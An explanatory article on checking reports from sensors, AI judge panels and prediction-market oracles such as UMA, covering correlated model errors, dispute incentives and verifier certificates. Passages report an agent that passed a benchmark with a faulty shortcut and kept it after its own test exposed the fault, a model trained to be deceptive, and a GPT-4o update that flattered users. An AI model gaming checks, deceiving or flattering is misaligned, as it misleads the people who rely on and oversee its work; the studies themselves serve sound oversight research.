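With a margin of half a degree, the three thermometers give intervals of 17.6–18.6, 17.9–18.9 and 30.5–31.5. If at most one thermometer is faulty, the true value must lie in at least two intervals, so the result is 17.9–18.6. The third interval does not overlap this range, so the third thermometer is faulty. In other cases, the intervals do not show which thermometer is faulty. If they were 17.0–18.2, 18.0–19.0 and 18.8–20.0, the middle one would overlap both of the others, and either of those could be wrong.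 The method would report 18.0–19.0, which includes values such as 18.5 that lie in only one thermometer's interval.

A faulty sensor can also report a uselessly wide interval. If the third thermometer reported 0–50, the result in the first example would grow to 17.6–18.9, wider than either working thermometer's interval. Marzullo proves that 3f + 1 sensors prevent this, because the result is then no wider than at least one working sensor's interval. If the program rejects any interval wider than a working sensor could report, 2f + 1 sensors are enough.

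These guarantees require sensors that measure the same quantity at the same moment. A program can use an older reading if it widens the interval by the most the temperature could have changed since then. The guarantees also require that no more than f sensors fail, and how likely that is depends on whether they fail independently. If each of three thermometers fails independently 1% of the time, at least two fail together about once in 3,400 readings. If every failure comes from a shared power supply, all three fail together once in 100 readings, and allowing for one fault no longer protects the result.

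Because the sensors must measure the same quantity, this approach could have given only limited help with the Paris temperature bets, which depended on one named airport station. A median across the region's stations would have been hard to shift with a single heat source, but it measures something different, since temperatures at an airfield and in a city centre can differ by several degrees even without tampering. Polymarket could have used the median only by writing it into the rules before trading began. Similarly, four more rain gauges in other districts would protect the crop insurer against tampering with the nearest one, but the median might show a wet June when the insured fields were dry.

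### Agreement among computers

So far, one program has received every reading. If several computers have to act on the readings, a faulty sensor can send 18°C to one and 31°C to another. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) models this situation as a commander sending orders to lieutenants by messenger. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he gave.

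Three generals cannot guarantee this if one may be a traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, because he receives the same messages in both cases. Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to show that tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. With four generals and one traitor, the lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority.

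The bound assumes that messages arrive, that recipients know who sent them, and that recipients can tell when a message is missing. It no longer applies if generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature. The second lieutenant would then have to produce a signed order to retreat, and the loyal generals could reach agreement however many traitors there were.

The agreement procedure makes all the working computers use the same value, but that value may still be false. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device can supply meaningless data, and they recommend several separate devices for important inputs. Seven oracle computers can reach agreement even if two of them fail in arbitrary ways, but if all seven read the same website, they will agree on any error it contains.

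| Method | What it provides | Participants for f faults | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | A value within the range of the correct readings | 2f + 1 | All measure the same quantity |
| Marzullo's intervals | A range that contains the true value | 2f + 1, or 3f + 1 if faulty intervals can be arbitrarily wide | Every working sensor's interval contains the true value |
| Byzantine agreement, unsigned | The same value at every working computer | 3f + 1 | Messages arrive and their senders are known |
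| Byzantine agreement, signed | The same value at every working computer | No fixed multiple of f | Nobody can forge a signature |

Commercial price feeds combine reports at two levels. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* describes feeds that draw on several operators of oracle computers, with each operator drawing on several data providers. This protects the feeds against both faulty computers and faulty providers.

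### How many independent reports a panel contains

Two attesters' errors are independent if learning that one is wrong does not change the probability that the other is wrong. If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. Frequent agreement does not rule out independence, because good judges mostly agree by being right. The relevant quantity is the correlation of their errors, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the judges always err together. When both have the error rate p,

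P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, both judges are wrong 5.5% of the time instead of 1%.

A formula from survey statistics extends this to larger panels. The average of n independent reports, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of reports has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The panel's average is therefore only as steady as that of a smaller number of independent reports,

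effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For nine judges with ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 9/5, or 1.8. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The formula measures how much the reports duplicate one another and does not account for their accuracy. Three judges with an average correlation of 0.56 have an effective number of 1.4. Adding a fourth judge that answers by coin flip halves the average correlation to 0.28 and raises the effective number to 2.2, although the coin carries no information about the correct answer.

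### Why AI judges make the same mistakes

AI judges can make the same mistake because they read the same faulty web page, learned the same misconception from overlapping training data, or received the same misleading instruction in their prompts. Using models from different companies removes some of these causes, but recent measurements suggest that much of the correlation between their errors remains.

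*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

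Some of these items are open to interpretation, so an "error" may be a defensible reading that most annotators did not share. That explains only part of the result, because the effective number rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one is known to be better. On RewardBench and two other sets of language questions, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But a payer would need an answer key to know in advance which model was best, so a panel can still protect against choosing a poor one.

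Kohli also tried several ways to make the judges less alike. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More complex voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method that improved results on one dataset and worsened them on another.

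Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent ones. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open models, each used with two kinds of prompt, had a correlation of only about 0.2. Part of that difference may be because the small models, which were right only 63% of the time, were partly guessing, and haphazard errors rarely coincide.

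Hossain and colleagues found little overlap between the errors of strong and weak judges, so they combined six leading models with five small ones. This raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

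The effective number can rise as decisions get worse, because an average over all pairs of judges can hide a group large enough to sway the vote. Hossain and colleagues simulated errors concentrated in a group of judges that tended to favour an answer because of its position on the page. As the share of affected cases rose to 20%, the correlation of the votes fell and the effective number appeared to grow from 3.4 to 6.0. Decisions backed by at least three-quarters of the judges were right 90% of the time when 5% of cases were affected, but 79% of the time when 20% were.

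Multiple-choice questions provide another way to measure independence, because models that err independently should often choose different wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many more models and found that accurate ones tended to agree more on their mistakes. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A payer therefore has to measure independence and cannot infer it from company names.

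### Three tests of AI models as oracles

Prediction markets are a natural test for AI judges because they publish thousands of questions with recorded outcomes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested a panel on 1,189 Kalshi questions from markets that closed in or after May 2025. The panel consisted of DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and a small OpenAI model, listed as GPT-5 nano in the paper's text and GPT-4o in its results tables. For each question, all three models received the same set of up to ten web sources. An answer counted as correct if it matched Kalshi's settlement.

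The best single model was right on 82.4% of the questions. A majority vote reached 82.9%, and weighting the votes by the models' stated confidence reached 83.4%. Kota estimates that independent models would have reached about 91%. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the panel was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The best voting method answered 12 more questions correctly than the best model. Kota calls this gain significant, but the reported tests compare the voting methods only with each other and with a debate, not with the best single model.

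The three models agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88.3% of them. They split two to one on the other 211, and the majority was right on only 57.8% of those. A split is therefore a good reason to ask a person. But about 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors were unanimous, so no way of counting the votes could have caught them.

Some of these errors came from the shared packet. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season, which he did. The packet contained ten sources about the season's hosts, but none mentioned him, and all three models answered "No". A fourth model given the same packet would probably have answered "No" too, whereas a weaker model with a more recent article could have answered correctly.

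Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, and accuracy fell by almost seven points to 76.1%. Most of the loss must have arisen before any model saw another's argument, because the models' unanimous answers before the discussion were already right only 80.2% of the time. The thesis instead attributes the drop to confidently wrong models persuading others that were right, but the models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, and a net loss of two is too small to explain it. The result is a reason to be wary of this set-up but weak evidence against debate in general.

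Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, studied 259 harder cases, all disputed Polymarket questions that UMA had since resolved. They asked five models with web search to answer each question three times and took each model's most frequent answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final decision in 89.6% of the cases, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, GPT-4o in 78.4%, and a version of GPT-4o built for search in 71.4%.

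These figures measure agreement with a vote. In the suit dispute, a model that accepted the BBC's description of Zelensky's outfit would count as wrong because UMA's voters had decided otherwise. If a model agrees with the vote in a share a of yes-or-no cases, and the vote itself is right in a share v, all that follows about the model's accuracy is

a + v − 1 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − v|.

If both shares were 90%, the model could be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time. Disputes about wording have no agreed answer key, so v is unknown.

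Some of the agreement may also come from the models having seen UMA's decision or hints of it. Wen and colleagues relied on an instruction in the prompt to limit the models to information from before the decision, so a model that came across later reports could have repeated the outcome. Even earlier pages can contain market prices or comments that reveal how the voters are leaning. Three answers from one model also shouldn't be counted as three separate opinions. Qwen Max gave the same answer every time in 96% of the cases, which shows that it was consistent but is little evidence that it was right.

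The third test, which Caldarelli cites, used settled Polymarket questions. According to Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, GPT-4o matched the recorded outcome for 99.7% of questions on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. It had trouble with the order of events and with counting, such as how often Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin in a month. Every market had more than $100,000 in trading, so the events probably had plenty of news coverage. Kota adds that Chainlink did not exclude events that might have appeared in GPT-4o's training data.

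| Study | Questions | Models | Result | Counted as correct | Disputed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kota | 1,189 from Kalshi | Panel of three | 82.9% by majority, 83.4% weighted | Kalshi's settlement | No separate figure |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 from Polymarket | Five, tested separately | 71.4% to 89.6% | UMA's final decision | All of them |
| Chainlink | 1,660 from Polymarket | GPT-4o alone | 89.3% | Polymarket's recorded outcome | No separate figure |

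Two of the percentages are almost identical, but the models and the questions both differed, so the match does not show that disputed questions are as easy as ordinary ones. Chainlink also has a commercial interest in its result, because it sells oracle services and already supplies the data that settle Polymarket's short-term cryptocurrency markets. Chainlink's *The Mechanics of a Prediction Market Oracle* says the two companies are exploring the use of its services for more subjective questions. Yet Chainlink doubts that combining different models is enough to remove their biases, given how much training data they share, and this counts against a simple version of the product it might sell. The measured correlations support Chainlink's doubt.

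### When another judge adds information

How much a second judge adds depends on how closely its errors correlate with the first judge's. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely and each judge is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. After one judge says "yes", the probability of "yes" is 90%. A second "yes" raises it to 98.8% if the judges' errors are independent, to 94.0% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and not at all if they always err together. A payer who assumes independence will be about 99% sure in all three cases, which is almost five percentage points too confident when the correlation is 0.5.

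To find out which case applies, the payer can try the judges on questions with known answers and check how the others did on those the first judge got wrong. In Kota's test, Llama was also wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong, so it could have corrected at most 23% of DeepSeek's errors. The trial can be small, since Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items. It should use the kind of case the panel will decide, because judges that err independently on sports results may make the same mistakes about politics.

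The payer must also know which judge to believe. On 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. Without an answer key, disagreement among the judges is more useful for flagging a possible error than for finding the right answer. Sending every split vote to a person who always answered correctly would have removed about 89 of the 203 errors made by Kota's panel. Unanimous answers with high average confidence were right 97.9% of the time, but they covered fewer than half of the questions, and Kota chose the confidence cut-off on the same data used to test it.

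When nine AI judges assess an agent's work from its closing summary, rerunning the program is usually more useful than adding a tenth judge, because a false statement in the summary can mislead all ten. A judge with different abilities may also help, if a trial on cases with known answers shows that it corrects more errors than it introduces.

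## Accepting a report unless it is challenged

A payer who uses a panel of judges pays all of them for every question, including the many that nobody would dispute. An optimistic oracle avoids most of that expense. It accepts one person's answer by default and calls on other attesters only if somebody challenges the answer before a deadline. UMA, which settles many of Polymarket's contracts, works this way.

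### From proposal to payout

Suppose Polymarket traders are betting on whether a mayor will resign by the end of June, and the mayor resigns on the 20th. A proposer submits the answer "Yes" to UMA and posts a bond, typically $750 according to Polymarket. If nobody challenges the answer within two hours, it becomes final, the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward, and the "Yes" shares pay out.

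The reward is usually $5, according to PolymarketGuide's *How Do Markets Resolve?* A proposer who owns no shares therefore needs at least a 99.3% (750/755) chance of being right to break even. But UMA takes only one proposal per request, so anyone who waits for certainty may lose the reward to somebody quicker. Many proposers acted too early and lost their bonds. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that in August 2025 UMA approved limiting proposals on Polymarket to a whitelist, initially of 37 addresses, though anyone may still challenge a proposal.

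A challenger posts a bond of the same size. After the first challenge, Polymarket's contract opens a replacement request, which a proposer can answer, instead of sending the market to a deciding vote. PolymarketGuide's *The Resolution Process* explains that people often wait for something to change before proposing again, because otherwise the second proposal would meet the same objection. If the mayor had only announced a resignation when the first proposal arrived, the second might come once the resignation took effect. If nobody challenges the second proposal, it settles the market.

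UMA's token holders still vote on the first proposal, because their vote determines who gets the two bonds. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audited new contracts connecting UMA to Polymarket, confirms that the market does not use the result. After the second proposal has led to a payout, voters may therefore still decide that the first was premature.

A challenge to the second proposal sends the market to a vote. People first debate the evidence in UMA's chat channels for 24 to 48 hours. Token holders then submit secret votes for a day and reveal them the next day. An answer wins with 65% of the tokens deposited for voting, according to UMA. A proposer who wins gets their bond back and half of the challenger's bond, while a challenger who wins gets part of the proposer's bond. A disputed market usually takes four to six days in total. Once it has paid out, no later vote changes the outcome.

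The new contracts set no upper limit on that time. OpenZeppelin points out that a market can stay unresolved indefinitely if the authorised operator never settles the request, so the procedure depends on a few trusted people even when nobody disputes the answer.

### What two hours of silence are worth

The design treats silence as evidence that a proposal is correct. This is reasonable only if somebody would have objected to a false one. That person must notice the error, be able to prove it, and gain enough from a challenge to make it worthwhile. Let d be the probability that all three conditions hold for a false proposal, and let e be the share of proposals that are false. If nobody challenges correct proposals, then

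P(false | unchallenged) = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)].

Suppose 20 proposals in every 1,000 are false. If each condition holds 95% of the time when the earlier ones do, d is about 86%, so challengers catch about 17 of the 20 and three stand. If nobody is watching, all 20 stand, and the payer learns nothing from the lack of a challenge. PolymarketGuide's *The Market Resolution Process*, written after a market on the Dodgers baseball team resolved wrongly, likewise says the system works "assuming someone is available to dispute any incorrect proposals".

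The gain from a challenge depends heavily on who makes it. Assume that a successful challenger receives half of the proposer's $750 and an unsuccessful one loses $750. Let q be the chance that the challenge succeeds, S the money the challenger would lose if the proposal stood, and c the cost of preparing the case. A challenge is worthwhile if

q(375 + S) > 750(1 − q) + c.

An outsider with no shares and no costs needs a chance of success above two-thirds for a dispute to be worthwhile. A trader with $10,000 at stake needs only about 7%, so the bond does little to discourage large holders from disputing answers that are probably right. A trader with $50 at stake needs about 64% and has to put up $750 for several days. If a thousand such traders would lose from the same error, each can reasonably hope that someone else will challenge it.

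### Counting disputes

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed Polymarket's dealings with UMA from blockchain records up to 30 November 2025. The data cover 185,550 questions, 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes. Of the disputes, 253 concerned replacement requests, meaning that someone had already challenged an earlier answer to the same question. Several quite different dispute rates can be calculated from these data.

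| Disputes counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,604 | 159,447 proposals | 1.0% |
| 1,351 on original requests | 182,671 questions sent to UMA | 0.7% |
| 253 on replacement requests | 159,447 proposals | 0.16% |
| 253 on replacement requests | 1,477 replacement requests | 17% |
| 711 under version 2 of the contracts | 27,831 first proposals on a request | 2.6% |
| 144 under version 4 | 55,132 first proposals on a request | 0.3% |

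UMA says that 99.8% of requests need no escalation. Nechepurenko's data give 99.8% if only disputes on replacement requests count as escalation, and 99.0% if all disputes do. UMA does not explain how it calculated its figure, and it also serves other customers, so the match may be a coincidence.

The comparison between versions is weak evidence that version 4's whitelist reduced disputes. Version 4 had the low dispute rate UMA hoped for, but version 3.1, which let anyone propose, had a rate of only 0.8%, and the versions handled different markets in different periods.

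A dispute rate is also a poor measure of how often UMA is wrong. UMA presents rare disputes as what game theory predicts, but disputes would also be rare if errors went unnoticed. Nechepurenko found that between September and November 2025, 99.8% to 99.9% of first proposals under version 4 agreed with the final outcome in settled cases. An unchallenged proposal becomes the final outcome, so an error can lower this percentage only if somebody challenges it. The percentage also gives a market with $300 million in trading the same weight as one with $3,000.

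A market's rules can change after it opens and before anyone proposes an answer. Polymarket sometimes publishes clarifications after trading has begun, although it says they cannot alter a question's fundamental intent. Nechepurenko paired question creators' clarifications with the requests they applied to. In 1,426 of 1,711 pairs (83%), the clarification came after the request was created but before the first proposed answer.

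The current contracts usually create the request when the market opens. The median wait from then until a first proposal ranged from two days to almost nine, depending on the contract version, so most clarifications were available to the proposer. They could still surprise a trader who had bought shares under the original wording, which was the losing side's complaint in the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale. In 51 pairs the clarification came after UMA had settled the request, though Nechepurenko cautions that this does not show that the clarification changed a result.

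### Adding a review after the vote

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026, about twice the number of disputes in Nechepurenko's data. Those data end six months earlier, when the volume of proposals was rising fast. Votes also outnumber disputed markets because a market challenged twice produces two votes.

Voters chose "too early" in 1,792 of the votes (53.9%), "yes" in 24.8%, "no" in 19.3% and "unknown" in 2.0%. A premature answer may turn out to be right, so the typical successful challenge corrects an answer's timing rather than a fraud. Liu and colleagues think voting suits such routine cases, but they worry that the winning vote defines the correct answer, which leaves no independent check if the voters are wrong. In March 2025 UMA's voters settled a $7 million market as if Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with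 the United States, although it had not yet done so.

Liu and colleagues would keep the vote and add an appeal. Before voting starts, their system estimates the most that anyone could gain from a false result, π, using the value of the positions still open. If a share α of the votes decides the outcome, voters must together put at risk deposits of at least

π / α.

With α at 65%, a possible gain of $650,000 requires deposits of $1 million. Voters who force a false result risk at least $650,000, so they cannot profit if that loss is certain. One deposit can back several markets, but a voter can lose it only once, so the system adds up each voter's share of the requirements across markets. A voter with $1 million could alone back one market that needs $600,000, but not two.

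The market pays out as soon as the vote is decided, while the deposits behind the winning answer stay locked. Liu and colleagues use 48 hours as a reference period. During that time anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds the result false, the voters responsible lose their deposits, which are used to compensate the people they harmed. The original payout still stands. Users get their money quickly but have to rely on compensation if the result was false.

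Voters also need a reason to check the evidence. Each market offers a fixed reward, which voters share in proportion to their deposits. A voter with a fifth of the deposits would receive $2 from a $10 reward, enough to cover a $1 check but not a $4 one. Liu and colleagues simulated the reward needed for markets on Polymarket that had gone to a UMA vote, using the deposits UMA's voters held at the time. They assumed average checking costs of $0.20 for an AI-assisted search, $1 for about five minutes of human work, or $4 for about 20 minutes. Rewards of about $20, $120 and $480, respectively, were enough for 99% of the markets. A forfeited $750 bond would cover any of these rewards.

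These amounts exclude 24 of the 3,029 markets with usable data, because all of UMA's deposits together could not have met the requirement for them. In those markets, a false result could have been worth more than the deposits needed to force it. The rewards are also low because one or a few large depositors are often enough. In the model, anyone who pays for a check learns the correct answer, so a lone voter never makes an honest mistake. A real voter could make one, and with so few voters, fewer people would be there to notice it.

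The guarantee that manipulation is unprofitable depends on stronger assumptions. Somebody must appeal every manipulated result in time, and the reviewer must always decide correctly. A mistaken reviewer would take deposits from honest voters. The guarantee also requires a single correct answer, and Liu and colleagues name the disputes over Zelensky's suit and Strategy's sale as cases outside their model. Their design saves work by reducing how often a platform relies on its trusted reviewer, but the reviewer still decides the cases that matter most.

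### Evidence that a challenger can replay

A developer could treat an agent's score in the same way, accepting it provisionally and letting another person or program contest it. But a challenger can do little with a bare score of 0.7. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that instead produces a certificate recording the task's requirements, the checks made on each one, and saved evidence that others can rerun.

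Several language models prepare the certificate, but an ordinary program calculates the verdict by fixed rules. One model derives the requirements from the original instructions without seeing the agent's account, so the agent cannot substitute an easier goal such as passing the supplied tests. A second model looks for ways that incorrect work could pass every proposed check or correct work could fail one. Other models choose the checks, run them on a copy of the finished files and review the evidence. The program rejects the work only if there is conclusive evidence that the work breaks a requirement. If a necessary check cannot run, the work does not receive a full pass.

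Sun and colleagues tested the method on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded attempts at each. The verifier had to pick out a successful attempt. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, it picked correctly 30 times. A verifier that used the same language model but gave scores picked correctly 24 times. A stronger published version of the scoring method, using a different model, was correct about 28 times.

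The margin may be partly due to the counting rule. The certificates sort attempts into a few grades, so ties are likely, and Sun and colleagues counted a task as a success if any attempt tied for first was successful. A payer who had to choose one of the tied attempts could do worse.

Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the verifier while it worked, so that it could correct mistakes before finishing. The agent's results improved on three benchmarks: from 8 to 11 of 12 mathematics problems, from 63 to 73 of 87 command-line tasks, and from 37 to 45 of 50 security tasks. The agent attempted each task once with the verifier and once without. The verifier made the runs about ten times as long, and they did not give the agent without it equal computing time, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

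One recorded attempt had earned full reward for work that broke a condition in its instructions. The task was to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector (a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks) faster than a standard program. Multiplying the vector by the matrix had to give the same result as multiplying it by the eigenvalue, within a small tolerance. The agent added a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that subtracts one number from another. When the two are nearly equal, rounding can turn the difference into zero.

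After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a matrix for which the two results differed. The second entry was 0.53 in one and 0 in the other. The benchmark's own tests had missed the fault because they checked the answer for only one matrix of each size. They generated another 100 per size to measure speed but did not check the results.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. It could also be an ordinary programming error, since the matrix that exposed it combines entries near 10²³ with entries below one, and few clients would use such a matrix. But the agent kept the shortcut even after its own later stress test reported the same kind of failure. Whichever name is right, anyone can settle a dispute over the program by running the saved matrix through it. A counterexample like this brings a challenger's chance of success, q, close to one and makes a case easier to prepare.

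The certificates can also be wrong. In two of the six tasks the verifier missed, it approved failed work because it relied on files the agent had left behind. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read an instruction too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks. A challenge procedure based on certificates would therefore need to let the other side respond. The saved evidence makes this possible because a reader can see which requirement the verifier misread.

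### Holding a payment and correcting a reward

Nechepurenko distinguishes three events that the phrase "the market has resolved" can cover: the oracle settles on an answer, the contract makes the payout enforceable, and the holder collects the money. An error is easiest to correct before the payout becomes enforceable. On Polymarket there may be no time to do this, since in at least 75,284 of 159,133 settlements the contract acted on the answer in the same transaction in which the oracle settled on it.

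A client who hires an agent can allow time for challenges by putting the fee in escrow, where a third party or a contract holds it until the challenge period ends. If a challenge succeeds, the client gets the money back and nothing else has to change.

A training reward affects more than the attempt that earned it, because training compares attempts at the same task. Suppose eight attempts all fail, but the verifier wrongly gives one a reward of 1 and the others 0. Training subtracts the average reward of 1/8 from each, so the false success counts as +7/8 and each of the other failures as −1/8. The update then makes the behaviour in the falsely rewarded attempt more likely and the behaviour in the others less likely. With correct rewards, all eight would count as zero and the group would not change the model.

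Before the update, the developer can correct the error completely by changing the reward from 1 to 0 and recalculating. After the update, the altered model produces the next attempts, and their rewards alter it again, so subtracting the first change from the final weights would not remove its later effects.

Delaying the update is the closest equivalent to escrow. A two-hour challenge period would add little to a ten-hour task. Waiting four to six days would be harder, because either training would continue and the rewards would arrive for attempts by an outdated version of the model, or training would stop and expensive computers would stand idle.

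Published examples of regrading come from evaluations, where the correction is simple. Cole and colleagues set the scores of eight hacked trials to zero, and Sun and colleagues re-examined 445 attempts that already had official scores. Neither set of scores was used to train a model.

Once a model has learned from false rewards, the developer can return to a checkpoint, a copy saved before the error. If the developer saves one every 50 steps and discovers at step 400 that a grader has been faulty since step 130, training must restart from step 100 and repeat 300 steps. That is a lot of computation to correct one bad score, but it may be worthwhile if the fault rewarded the same bad habit hundreds of times. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly withdrew a released update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users and restored the earlier version. It attributed the problem partly to a new reward signal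 based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

All these remedies depend on somebody finding the error. A false "Yes" on Polymarket takes money from the holders of "No" shares, who then have a reason to object. An undeserved training reward takes no money from anyone at the time. It later leaves the developer with a worse model, but the developer can't challenge the reward without first finding it among thousands of attempts. A vendor that sold the faulty grader has little reason to advertise the fault. A client with a fee in escrow has a clear interest in challenging the work, whether it is good or bad.

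Wrong rejections create the opposite problem, because the agent gains from contesting them. If training rewarded successful appeals and failed appeals carried no penalty, an agent would learn to appeal every rejection.

A developer can create the missing incentive to challenge reports by rewarding a second model for each counterexample that works when someone else runs it. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues used an attacking model in a similar way in their hardening experiments, though it attacked the verifier before training rather than individual rewards afterwards. Rewarding counterexamples works when a program can demonstrate the fault, as in the eigenvalue task, but not for judging the quality of a research report.

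Random audits are useful for work of that kind because they do not depend on a complaint. If 20 of 1,000 accepted attempts are false and reviewers examine 50 at random, they will find one on average. The other 19 false rewards stand, but the developer has a rough estimate of how common they are.

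## Paying attesters to agree: deposits, bribery and the cost of corruption

UMA's token holders vote on disputed questions. Because there is no known correct answer to check their votes against, UMA rewards those who vote with the majority and takes part of the deposit from those who don't. Whether this produces true answers depends on how each voter expects the others to vote.

### Voting for what others will vote for

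The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk to each other. Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, gives the example of two prisoners in separate rooms, each with the same list of eight numbers. The guards will release them only if both pick the same number. If they picked at random, they would match one time in eight. But one of the numbers is 100,000, and the others are like 14,237. Most people pick 100,000 because it stands out and they expect the other prisoner to think so too. Such an answer is called a focal point, or Schelling point.

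Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, proposed SchellingCoin, which uses the truth as a focal point. People report a figure such as the dollar price of ether. Each person first commits to a number by submitting it in coded form, then reveals it. The contract ranks the reports and pays everyone whose report falls in the middle half. A reporter who cannot coordinate with the others does best to give the real price, since the others will probably give it too. Buterin compares this to detectives questioning suspects separately, because the suspects' stories are much more likely to match if they are true.

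For a yes-or-no question, let 0 and 1 be the two answers and P the reward for voting with the majority. Each voter then faces these payoffs.

| | You vote 0 | You vote 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Others vote 0 | P | 0 |
| Others vote 1 | 0 | P |

If everyone votes the same way, whether 0 or 1, anyone who switches loses P. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The payoffs in the table don't depend on the true answer, so a dishonest majority is as stable as an honest one once voters expect it.

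*SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets on blockchains, compares this to Keynes's beauty contest, in which judges try to guess the other judges' favourite. It adds that such votes often work because the truth is the obvious answer for voters to coordinate on. The truth is less obvious when the question's wording is open to interpretation. In the dispute over Zelensky's suit, UMA's earlier decision about a similar outfit gave voters something else to coordinate on, regardless of their own view.

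In 2014, Buterin noted that anyone with more than half of the votes can set the result, and that a group with 49% might succeed by announcing a false value in advance, since others would follow for fear of being left out. In theory, even a group with 1% could succeed by also offering a tiny payment to those who report its preferred value. Buterin called that conclusion "obviously absurd" in practice because it is hard to move everyone away from an established focal point at once. A subtler risk is that reporters with a financial stake in the price might all shift their reports slightly in the same direction. Rounding the price to two significant digits would make this harder.

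### Paying for information instead of agreement

Peer prediction also scores people without an answer key, but it rewards a report for helping to predict other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one of them was to give its answer, A_t, before and after reading a second model's answer, A_s. The second model then scores

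log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t).

If reading A_s raises the expert's estimate from 40% to 80%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the estimate falls from 40% to 20%, the score is −0.69. The method adds up these scores for every pair of answers and every expert. A separate score rewards the experts for accurate probabilities.

Peer prediction differs most clearly from a majority vote when everybody says "yes" to every question. A Schelling vote pays all of them in full. Under peer prediction, an expert that knows about the habit already gives "yes" a probability of 100%, so another "yes" adds no information and earns zero.

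Qiu and colleagues use a theorem from earlier work that everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. The theorem assumes that all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are correlated. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided there are many participants and experts, all drawn from the same population.

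The theorem allows ties, because if every participant swapped "yes" and "no" and the experts knew it, the answers would predict one another just as well as before. It also covers only what one participant can gain by deviating alone, not what a group could gain by colluding.

The experiments used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and questions from 85 fields. In one, Qiu and colleagues took an eight-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive and retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. It recovered most of its lost truthfulness, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on an AI judge's scores worked less well, even with a seven-billion-parameter judge. In another comparison, AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the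 size gap was more than a hundredfold.

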